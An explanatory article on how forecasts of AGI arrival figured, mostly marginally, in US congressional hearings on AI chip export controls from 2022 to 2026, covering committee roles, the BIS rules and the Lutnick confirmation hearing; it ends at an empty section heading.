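# Claims about AGI timelines in congressional hearings on chip export controls

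## Committees, chip controls and terms

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. These chips supply most of the computing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Congressional committees hold hearings to question the officials who run BIS, executives whose companies sell or use the chips, and outside analysts. Since 2023, witnesses at some of these hearings have told members that AI could match or exceed human beings within a few years.

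How valuable a chip control seems depends on when someone expects human-level AI. Suppose a control keeps Chinese developers short of compute for four years, until Chinese factories make up the difference. For someone who expects human-level AI in three years, the control covers the period that matters most. Someone who expects it in twenty years may care more about American firms' lost sales and the boost to China's own chip industry.

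### Which committee does what

BIS can issue, change or drop a chip control without a vote in Congress. Congress can overrule the bureau by passing a law, and it can pressure it by questioning its officials or holding up nominees. Different committees hold these powers.

In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee writes export control law. Its *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) give the full committee responsibility for legislation and oversight on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind BIS's controls, and on licenses for "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. The rules don't assign the subject to any of the seven subcommittees, but the chairman can refer a matter to one of them, which may then hold the hearing. To advance a bill, the committee votes on it at a meeting called a markup, with a majority of members present. Except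 in extraordinary circumstances, the bill does not go to the full House until the committee has approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains that other committees may claim a share of the same bill because the House defines committee subjects in broad terms that can overlap.

In the Senate, the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs handles export controls. Vote Smart's *Legislative Committees* reproduces the list of subjects on which the Senate sends bills to Banking, which includes "Export controls" along with deposit insurance and monetary policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Appointee Positions Requiring Senate Confirmation and Committees Handling Nominations* (2021), Banking also handles nominations for the under secretary for industry and security, who runs BIS, and for two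 assistant secretaries for export administration and enforcement.

Confirmation is not the end of Banking's dealings with the under secretary. Alan Estevez, who then held the post, was the sole witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Export Controls* (2022), an oversight hearing held three months before the first of the large chip rules. The committee can call executives too. On December 3, 2026 its members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China, a hearing that McGuire (2026) reviews in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

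A separate committee, Commerce, Science, and Transportation, handles the nominee for secretary of commerce. The secretary outranks the under secretary and so has great influence over chip licenses, but is also responsible for telecommunications, technical standards, weather forecasting and fisheries. Chip controls come up at the confirmation hearing only if the nominee raises them or a senator uses questioning time on them.

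The House also has a special committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, known as the Select Committee, which has held some of the most quoted hearings but has the least formal power. *H. Res. 11* (2023), which created it, denies it authority "to take legislative action on any bill or resolution." It may investigate, hold public hearings and recommend policy, but it must pass its legislative proposals to the standing committees, which are permanent and have power over bills. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* records that the House re-established it for the Congress that began in January 2025. The activity list in POPVOX's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* reflects these limits, with 11 hearings and no markups.

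Members of the Select Committee can still introduce bills in their own names. At a hearing in June 2025, the chairman, John Moolenaar, said he had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. A bill like that needs another committee's approval, so a forecast that impresses the Select Committee can't affect a law unless at least one other committee also acts.

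AI and China also come up in other hearings. *Hearings*, an unofficial and incomplete tracker, lists a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee hearing on China's challenge to American AI leadership in December 2025 and a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in March 2026.

### The parts of a hearing

The written statement is the first of four places where a hearing leaves evidence. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in its *Rules of the Select Committee*, asks for the statement at least two business days before the hearing, as does House Foreign Affairs. Neither committee's rules set a length, so witnesses have room there to define AGI, give a range of dates and cite evidence. Foreign Affairs bars witnesses from revising the statement after the hearing. Witnesses from outside government also disclose whether they serve as a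 director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. This disclosure matters for forecasts from AI executives, whose companies may gain or lose from the controls under discussion.

The witness then gives an oral statement. Foreign Affairs limits it to a brief summary of the written one, and the Select Committee allows five minutes, or roughly 700 words, unless the chair grants more. A witness may therefore cut a forecast that fills a page of the written statement to a clause, or omit it.

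Members then take turns asking questions, normally for five minutes each. At Foreign Affairs the five minutes include the witness's reply, and the time limit encourages short answers in other committees too. A witness may say "two or three years" without defining AGI or giving a probability. Members also choose the subject, so an official who wrote nothing about AGI may give a date because a member asked for one, and a witness whose statement contains a detailed forecast may not be asked about it.

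After the hearing, members can send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. Select Committee members have one week to submit them, and the answers go into the hearing record. Witnesses have time to consult colleagues and lawyers, so a written answer may be more guarded than a spoken one. It may also contain a forecast that nobody mentioned at the hearing, and it usually appears after press coverage has ended.

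Senate committees follow much the same sequence under their own rules. In either chamber, searching only the transcript can miss a forecast, and a quotation from a written statement does not show that any member heard or read it. The Select Committee swears in its witnesses, while Foreign Affairs lets the chairman decide whether to do so. An oath exposes a witness to punishment for knowingly false testimony, but does not make a forecast more accurate.

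### The chip controls since 2022

The executive branch, not Congress, made every change listed here. The entries up to August 2025 are based on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the last is based on *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

- October 2022: BIS required licenses to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making such chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, which pass data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.
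- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to the A800 and H800, using a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. BIS also applied license requirements to companies headquartered in China wherever in the world they operated. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20.
- January 2025: The diffusion rule set up a worldwide licensing system. It exempted the United States and 18 partner countries, limited the total computing power that most other countries could import, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. It also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed AI models.
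- April 2025: BIS required a license to sell the H20 in China. The Congressional Research Service's table puts this in May, but its notes cite an Nvidia filing from April.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, the MI308, to China. Under the terms, the US government would receive 15% of the proceeds.
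- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. BIS then replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS required a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go to a data center that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users, and formally removed most of the diffusion rule. It took effect on November 19.

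The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That equals about 760 H100s. Before this rule, a Chinese company could rent chips it could not lawfully buy if they were in a third country. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

Most of these measures require a license rather than ban sales outright, so much depends on how BIS treats applications. BIS normally refuses them under a presumption of denial but may grant them under case-by-case review. For example, BIS required a license for the H20 chip and then approved its sale within about four months, with no new law in between.

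### Terms for advanced AI

Witnesses use several names for the AI they expect, and a predicted date for one doesn't apply to the others. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, but speakers vary the definition. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, describing AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention." His definition adds the ability to act independently, so a system that answered every question as well as an expert, but acted only when told to, would meet the first definition and not his.

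Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. This is a higher bar than AGI, so a forecast of AGI in 2028 leaves open whether superintelligence follows in months or decades. The term also has an unrelated official use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November 2026 rule, uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" as a label for hardware already on sale, not as a forecast.

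Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "powerful AI" for AI that works like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and spells this out in a list of abilities. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on a system's effects, it could include a system with large gaps in its abilities and would exclude a very capable one that hardly anyone used.

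### Kinds of claim and grades of effect

A timeline claim is a statement about when any of these kinds of AI will arrive. It is a dated claim if it includes a specific deadline, as in "AGI will arrive by 2028" or "within three years." Events can prove a dated claim wrong if the speaker has said what would count as AGI.

In an undated claim, the speaker says only that AGI is near. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made one at the June 2025 hearing: "these very advanced capabilities may be here sooner than anyone is prepared for." Beall presented this as a common view in San Francisco and said in the same sentence that nobody knows the timelines. Such a claim conveys urgency, and almost no later event could refute it.

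A conditional claim describes what would follow if the AI arrived, without predicting when or whether it will. Beall also made one, telling members that "if any Nation today develops ASI," the result could be a crisis. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years off could agree with that. In a hearing, conditional claims and claims about timing often come minutes apart, and a listener can easily carry the urgency of one over to the other.

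Three grades describe how a claim about AGI timelines affected a bill, rule or license decision, based only on the reasons that officials and members of Congress gave in public. A claim is decisive if the stated case for the action fails without it, contributing if it is one reason among several, and absent if it does not appear. For example, if the sponsors of an imaginary bill to ban a chip for three years argue only that AGI will arrive within that time, the claim is decisive. If they also cite Chinese military use of the chip, which would justify the ban on its own, the claim is contributing. If a legislator privately found a forecast persuasive but never mentioned it, the grade would still be absent.

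## Hearings in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, chip controls and AGI mostly came up in separate congressional hearings. Commerce Department officials explained the controls to the foreign affairs, banking and commerce committees and to the Select Committee, and discussed Chinese weapons, surveillance and Huawei. Executives and scientists gave their forecasts to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, which does not oversee export controls. The two subjects came up together a few times. The clearest case was in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same testimony to give senators a two-to-three-year forecast and ask them to protect the supply of chips.

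### The officials' reasons

Commerce officials answered for the controls at these hearings, among others:

| Date | Committee | Hearing | Commerce witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2023 | House Foreign Affairs | Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression | Alan Estevez |
| May 31, 2023 | Senate Banking | Countering China | Thea Rozman Kendler |
| July 20, 2023 | Select Committee | The Biden Administration's PRC Strategy | Thea Rozman Kendler |
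| October 4, 2023 | Senate Commerce | CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight | Gina Raimondo |
| December 12, 2023 | House Foreign Affairs (oversight subcommittee) | Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II | Matthew Axelrod and Thea Rozman Kendler |
| March 21, 2024 | House Foreign Affairs | Countering China on the World Stage | Alan Estevez |

Estevez, who ran BIS, justified chip export controls without mentioning a deadline at the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023). He cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which technology that commercial firms acquire also reaches the armed forces. He also cited China's stated aim of global dominance in AI. He told members that a powerful chip of the kind found in consumer goods could also run mass surveillance in Xinjiang or help to model nuclear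 missiles.

Members mostly asked whether BIS was enforcing its rules. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, said that from January to March 2022 BIS had denied 8 percent of applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List, its list of buyers that need a special license, and had approved more than $23 billion worth. Estevez replied that the list was never a blanket embargo. The rule for Huawei, which he had inherited from the previous administration, still allowed sales of technology below the level of 5G and cloud computing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, thought approval rates were misleading because companies seldom apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse. Young Kim, a California Republican, asked why additions to the list had fallen from 147 in 2020 to 68 in 2022, and Estevez disputed that the rate was declining.

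Four officials from different agencies testified that day, and members also asked about a Chinese spy balloon, the origin of COVID-19 and arms for Taiwan. During the opening statements and questioning by the first fourteen members, Estevez's remark about dominance was the only mention of AI, and nobody mentioned AGI. When Kathy Manning, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about export control agreements with Japan and the Netherlands, Estevez said he could discuss them only in a closed hearing. Officials may therefore have given members other reasons in private.

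Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, made a similar case. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023) presented the bureau's work to Senate Banking as part of countering China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Biden Administration's PRC Strategy* (2023) lists her as a witness for Commerce that July, alongside officials from the State and Defense departments. According to The Washington Times (2023), she told the committee that sanctions and export controls were limiting China's military buildup, including work on "brain warfare" and toxin weapons. AI does come up in *House Select Committee on the CCP* (2023), a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA, which says Kendler described the October 2022 chip rule as a curb on China's military use of AI and supercomputing. The same summary lists members' concerns as the privacy of Americans' data, Chinese-owned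 property and critical minerals.

Commerce Secretary Raimondo testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in October 2023, after Huawei had released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Critics took the phone as evidence that the controls were failing. The hearing was mainly about federal subsidies for American chip factories, but when asked about Huawei, Raimondo called the reports "incredibly disturbing" and said that her department needed more tools and resources for enforcement. BIS tightened the chip controls about two weeks later.

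The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up BIS again that December, in a hearing that its *Subcommittee Hearing Announcement* (2023) described as a review of export controls in an era of strategic competition. The subcommittee's chairman, Brian Mast, told Kendler, "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter." In *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), Axelrod said his job as head of enforcement was to deny hostile states unauthorized access to American technology. But the questions centered on a deal over an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*, a report in the trade newsletter WTTL.

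Estevez returned in March 2024 with a State Department colleague (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul Announces Hearing on Countering China*, 2024). He told members that SMIC, the Chinese company that made the chip in Huawei's phone, had potentially broken American rules. McCaul cited the spy balloon and China's hypersonic missiles, and warned of a growing "surveillance state and war machine" (*Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China*, 2024). He used the same phrase two months later in support of a bill on AI exports (*Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024).

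None of these arguments depends on when AGI arrives. The officials were defending rules aimed at existing uses of AI and computing, and their critics in Congress accused them of applying those rules too loosely. A forecast of AGI would have given the critics another reason for strictness, but they could already cite weapons, surveillance and Huawei.

### Two hearings in July 2023

Forecasts came up in "Oversight of AI", a series of six hearings that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Amodei testified at the second hearing, on July 25, 2023, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

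Extrapolating from the systems of the time, Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps in a large-scale biological attack. This forecast is not about AGI, since a system could help with such an attack and still fail at most office work. He also described a more distant risk that autonomous AI could threaten humanity as a whole, but he gave no date for it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes his description of this second risk.

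Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment through chips to the models stored on companies' servers. He argued that this would preserve the American lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He therefore combined a near-term forecast with a request to protect chips, a year and a half before such requests became common. But his forecast of two or three years only loosely supported the request, because justifying any particular export control would also have required an estimate of how long it could hold back a hostile state. Hawley's questions about the supply chain concerned America's access to chips more than China's. He asked about Chinese-made components and about what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips.

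Bengio said that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. That range was too wide to settle a dispute over chips. He also said that humans could lose control of an AI system "in as little as a few years", in a passage that Wasil and Durgin also quote. He singled out five years as the worrying case because society would need longer than that to prepare. This argument holds even if AGI is unlikely within five years, as long as the chance is too large to ignore. Bengio used it to call for regulation and safety research.

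In his best-known remark, Russell said that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion if researchers succeeded in building it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of the whole series, puts this at about 222 times the value of the American stock market and notes that Russell did not explain the estimate at the hearing. The shortest timeline Leach quotes is from Senator Blumenthal, who said that "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away." He nevertheless doubted that anyone would pause development, which he compared to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell had signed a public letter that spring asking AI companies to pause for six months.

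The House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on critical technologies the next evening, and the transcript, *Commanding Heights* (2023), shows that its members were also worried about AI. Krishnamoorthi said that AI's computational power was doubling every six to ten months, so Congress could not hesitate. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, feared that AI weapons could become more dangerous than nuclear ones. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a research organization, spoke of catastrophic risks and biological incidents. But during the opening statements and the first twelve members' questions, nobody mentioned AGI or the forecasts that senators had heard a day earlier. The arguments for controls again concerned surveillance, the Chinese military and the theft of American technology.

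Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist, did argue for delaying China. While discussing American investment there, he said that the United States could not stop China from getting many advanced technologies, but could slow it down "in the time dimension." He wanted to combine the delay with more spending on American science, so that the United States would lead in a growing number of technologies. Later witnesses who expected AGI soon would make the same argument with AGI as the endpoint. Wolfe gave no endpoint, so it was unclear from his argument how long a delay would be enough.

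Gorman pointed out that a control can also come too late. Chinese experts had listed lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars see, as a weak point around 2018, when American companies dominated the market. By 2023 China had its own lidar makers. Restricting a product at that stage, she said, could leave a gap in the market for others to fill or push Chinese firms to skip to a newer design. She wanted the government to set up a center to look for such weak points continuously. Her concern was the timing of Chinese progress in each technology, which can be checked against products on sale, whereas a predicted date for AGI can't be checked until AGI arrives or the date passes without it.

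### Chips and forecasts in the same room

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard the forecasts, published a short framework for an AI law. It proposed licenses for developers of the most advanced models, and called for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of AI models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. The senators justified the chip controls on grounds of national security and human rights abuses, as BIS officials did, and gave no deadline for AGI.

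William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified at the 2023 AI oversight hearing on the framework. He warned that customers who could not buy American chips would buy someone else's, and that software developers would follow them. This was Nvidia's chief objection to controls, and it did not require a position on when AGI would come. Leach quotes Dally's conclusion that Congress had to weigh national security against "preserving the U.S. lead."

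AGI and export controls next appeared together in the May 2024 policy roadmap of four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. In the roadmap, which Wasil and Durgin quote, the senators acknowledged that AGI had no agreed definition. They asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it was and assess how dangerous it would be. They also suggested working out when export controls should apply to powerful AI systems. These were separate items, and the senators could hardly use a date for AGI to justify a control while they were still asking how likely AGI was.

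Former insiders gave more definite dates at the last Judiciary hearing, on September 17, 2024. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, said it was plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which provides a rough test of his claim. Saunders pointed to the results of OpenAI's new o1 model in a programming competition but said significant gaps remained. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said many people inside the leading companies expected that they might reach AGI in ten or twenty years, and some thought it could be one to three years away. Toner was well placed to know what her former colleagues believed, but their beliefs are only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive.

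Both witnesses used these dates to argue for outside scrutiny of AI companies and protection for employees who report dangers. If a company may build something hazardous within three years, Congress needs a way to learn about it before then. This argument holds whether or not China is close behind, whereas the case for chip controls also depends on a claim about China.

A week earlier, on September 10, Blumenthal had questioned executives of American chipmakers about their products turning up in Russian weapons, as chairman of a different panel, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by its Democratic majority's staff, followed in December and examined how BIS enforced its semiconductor rules. The chips in Russian missiles and drones are mostly ordinary components, far weaker than the processors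 that train AI models. In 2024, much of Congress still understood "chip export controls" to mean keeping parts like these from the Russian military.

### What the study of the Judiciary series found

Leach analyzed all six hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She recorded each witness's affiliation and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. In three recurring themes, industry witnesses, and then senators, described AI as enormously beneficial, as inevitable, and as an expression of American values in competition with China's. Leach calls the third theme "AI nationalism."

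She observed that senators tended to drop the qualifications that witnesses had included. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told them that future tools might help to cure cancer and that current ones could not. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." A forecast can lose its qualifications in the same way, as when someone repeats "plausible in as little as three years" as "three years."

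The belief that AGI is inevitable can support either looser or tighter chip controls, depending on whether the speaker thinks that scarce chips would slow China down. Dally told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. If he is right, restrictions look futile. But someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may also conclude that the United States must get there first, and so favor restricting chips, which, unlike software, have to cross borders physically.

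Leach argues that these shared assumptions favored the industry by making strong regulation seem impossible or un-American. Some of the quotations support this, such as Blumenthal's doubts about a pause, but he also proposed requiring developers to have a license, which goes well beyond the light regulation the industry preferred. Leach says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants," although her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She also starts from the view that AI companies will never deliver what they promise, and treats claims about future AI as rhetoric without asking which were reasonable. She gives representative quotations but no counts, so readers cannot tell from the study how many witnesses gave a date or mentioned chips.

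### The Manhattan Project recommendation

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission explicitly made AGI part of competition with China. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, and congressional leaders appoint its twelve members. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating, so that manufacturers fill those orders first.

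The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but also said it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The first description matches how most people use the term, while the second is close to superintelligence, so two readers could disagree by years about when the program had succeeded. The recommendation gave no date for either. The word "racing" implies that China is a serious competitor and that AGI is near enough to justify a crash program, but the recommendation itself gave no evidence for either claim.

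This was nonbinding advice to Congress, not testimony. The proposed program would speed the United States up, whereas chip controls are supposed to slow China down. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took up the Manhattan Project comparison at the Select Committee's hearing in June 2025.

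## Confirmation hearings for Commerce officials in early 2025

On January 29, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for secretary of commerce. In about three hours of testimony, only one senator mentioned AGI, and he was asking about domestic regulation. Several senators wanted to know what had gone wrong with chip controls, which were supposed to keep Chinese developers well behind. Nine days before the hearing, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that seemed to rival leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on January 27.

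Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opened by telling Howard Lutnick that export controls were near the top of his list of duties and that the job "just got a lot bigger" because of DeepSeek. She also described a "foot race" with China in which the secretary would help set the rules (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Opening Remarks During Howard Lutnick's Nomination Hearing for Secretary of Commerce*, 2025). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, named export controls first among the department's key issues, according to the official record (Senate Commerce Committee, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2025).

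Neither Cruz nor Cantwell spent much questioning time on the subject. Cruz asked about radio spectrum, oil and gas in the Gulf, technical standards and rural broadband. Cantwell twice began a question with AI and export controls, but moved on to cryptocurrency both times. Lutnick's firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, had invested in Tether, which issues a digital token tied to the dollar, and she asked how he would stop criminals and hostile states from using the token. Axios' *Senators probe Lutnick's approach to AI, tariffs and spectrum* (2025) reported that the hearing produced few policy specifics.

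### Lutnick's case for stronger controls

In Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, Lutnick tells Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, that DeepSeek relied on an openly available Meta model and on large numbers of Nvidia chips, which it obtained by finding ways around the rules. He said China was free to compete but should "stop using our tools to compete with us." He told Todd Young of Indiana that DeepSeek had built its model cheaply with what it had taken or stolen from American companies.

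He proposed backing export controls with tariffs. Without tariffs, he told Ted Budd of North Carolina, the controls were "like a whack-a-mole model" in which the United States blocked one route and China found another. He argued that refusing to export would be more effective if China also lost access to American customers when it evaded a control. He promised to be "very strong" on the issue and to enforce restrictions rigorously. Some senators later said the H200 decision broke that pledge.

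This argument, like the one officials made in 2023 and 2024, does not depend on when AGI arrives. Lutnick said the United States "must stay in the lead", but he did not identify a point after which the lead would no longer be needed.

Chip controls also address only part of Lutnick's complaint. They do not stop anyone from downloading an open model such as Meta's. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, suggested another explanation for DeepSeek's progress, that it might have used distillation, which he described as asking an American model a million questions and copying what it does. Controls could make distillation harder, because a developer still needs chips to train a model on the answers, but they could not stop Chinese developers from obtaining those answers.

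Senators disagreed about what had failed in the chip controls. Budd said that DeepSeek had allegedly used older chips that complied with the export rules. In a letter sent after the hearing and posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and wrote that it had needed a large stock of Nvidia's H800 chips, and possibly some of the more powerful H100s. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and they accused the Commerce Department of giving in to corporate lobbying and closing the gap too late. If they were right, BIS needed to write stricter rules faster. Lutnick put more weight on evasion, which calls for better enforcement of existing rules.

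In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, questioned whether controls on advanced chips would slow China down, since DeepSeek said it had trained its model on less advanced ones. He asked Lutnick to help find an approach that dealt with China's military modernization, and Lutnick answered "Absolutely." Moran did not conclude that the government should give up on the controls.

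Moran had doubts about how much time a chip control can gain. No senator at Lutnick's hearing asked how much time was needed, which depends on when AGI might arrive, though the hearing would have been a natural place to ask.

Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, was worried about what DeepSeek could already do. He doubted that China had built a better model for less money, and Lutnick replied that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it." Curtis then asked how to hold China accountable. He also called DeepSeek "TikTok on steroids", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party might use it to influence Americans, as many in Congress feared it could use TikTok. Lutnick answered the question about accountability by calling for "reciprocity", treating China as it treats the United States, but he did not get to the concern about influence, according to the transcript published by Curtis's office,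 *Senator questions Commerce Secretary nominee Howard Lutnick on China's unfair trade practices*.

### The question about AGI

Budd brought up AGI an hour and three-quarters into the hearing. He asked whether Lutnick was concerned that Congress was busy regulating American AI "at the expense of China taking the lead and unlocking AGI" first. Rev's transcript has a blank in place of Lutnick's reply, but Budd then asked how the country could avoid "that trap", which suggests that Lutnick had agreed. Lutnick said that the United States had built the world's greatest technology companies by doing the internet "the American way", and that it should now set AI standards for other countries to meet.

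Budd assumed that AGI was achievable and that it mattered who got there first. He gave no date and did not say it was close, so this was barely a timeline claim. He also used this premise to argue against domestic regulation. About two and a half minutes earlier, he had asked about DeepSeek, and Lutnick had answered with his case for export controls and tariffs. Neither man connected that exchange to AGI. The following week, the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority published highlights of the hearing, *Senators Agree, Howard Lutnick Will Refocus Commerce Department on American Innovation* (2025), which described Budd's question as one about regulating AI while China takes the lead and left out AGI.

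Other senators spoke of a race without saying what its end point was. Fischer said that the United States was in "a dead heat" with China. Schmitt hoped that DeepSeek would be "a Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science and space. He wanted the government to respond with more innovation and less control over AI companies. Like Cantwell's "foot race", these remarks convey urgency, but someone with no opinion about AGI could have made them.

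The hearing came closest to discussing risks from future AI when senators asked about the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Biden administration had set up to develop tests and standards for AI models. Nobody asked how capable the models would be by the time the standards were ready. Cruz said the institute had politicized AI standards. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, thought both parties had broadly supported it and asked what would replace it. Lutnick proposed following the department's approach to cybersecurity, in which it publishes voluntary standards for companies. When Cantwell pressed him on the institute, he said he favored "standards not safety", though the two might turn out to be "the exact same concept."

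Lutnick made one forecast about AI with a date attached. Asked about criminals who use Tether, he said the government's AI tools would "rip illicit activity out of stablecoins within a year or two." This prediction was about police software and was much easier to check than a date for AGI. In a written follow-up, Cantwell asked whether the country had to wait for future technology before it could fight illegal finance, and Lutnick answered "No."

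### The written answers

Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee sent Lutnick more than 200 written questions. The committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) does not mention AGI or superintelligence in either the questions or his answers. Cantwell wrote 109 of the questions, four of which concerned export controls on AI.

The first of the four asked how Lutnick would get the controls right and keep them focused on "the most current threats." He pointed to Trump's January 20 trade memorandum, which ordered a review of export controls, and added, "As I have not been confirmed, I cannot speak to those efforts." Cantwell also asked what he expected to happen to the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued two weeks before the hearing. He said he was "not in a position to predict the outcome." BIS dropped the rule in May, with Lutnick in charge of the department.

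Her fourth question was about BIS funding. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had said that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier and twice as many license requests. Lutnick called proper funding critical but named no figure. He was no more specific when John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how he would protect American technology without making American companies less competitive. Lutnick called this "a central question moving forward" and promised to consult Congress, industry and the public. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois asked about American parts in an Iranian drone that Ukraine had shot down. In 2024, a Senate subcommittee had taken up the same concern about ordinary components.

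These answers are typical of confirmation hearings, where nominees need votes and making a prediction can only lose votes. If Lutnick had told senators that AGI would arrive by 2028, some would have thought him gullible, and others would have asked why he was not proposing far stricter controls. He also had no authority yet to speak for the department, and the president would set the policy anyway. When Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether he would cut broadband funding on Trump's orders, Lutnick said several times that he worked for the president. Lutnick would not even predict the fate of a rule he was about to inherit, so he was unlikely to volunteer a date for AGI, and his silence is weak evidence about what he believed.

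The senators' silence about AGI is better evidence, because they chose their own subjects and weren't the ones seeking confirmation. All 26 who attended asked questions. Only one, Budd, mentioned AGI, while at least eight mentioned fish, which Commerce regulates through its ocean and weather agency. Some of the others may have had views about AGI that they saw no reason to raise with a financier. But if many of them had thought that the new secretary's chip decisions would determine who reached AGI first, more of them would probably have brought it up.

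Lutnick promised senators that he would enforce the controls strictly. In *Lutnick Is the Forward-Thinking Leader Focused On Jobs We Need*, a floor speech published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz recalled that the committee had approved the nomination by 16 votes to 12. The full Senate confirmed Lutnick in February. When he defended the H200 policy before Congress in 2026, members could compare it with what he had told them as a nominee.

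### Kessler and other nominees

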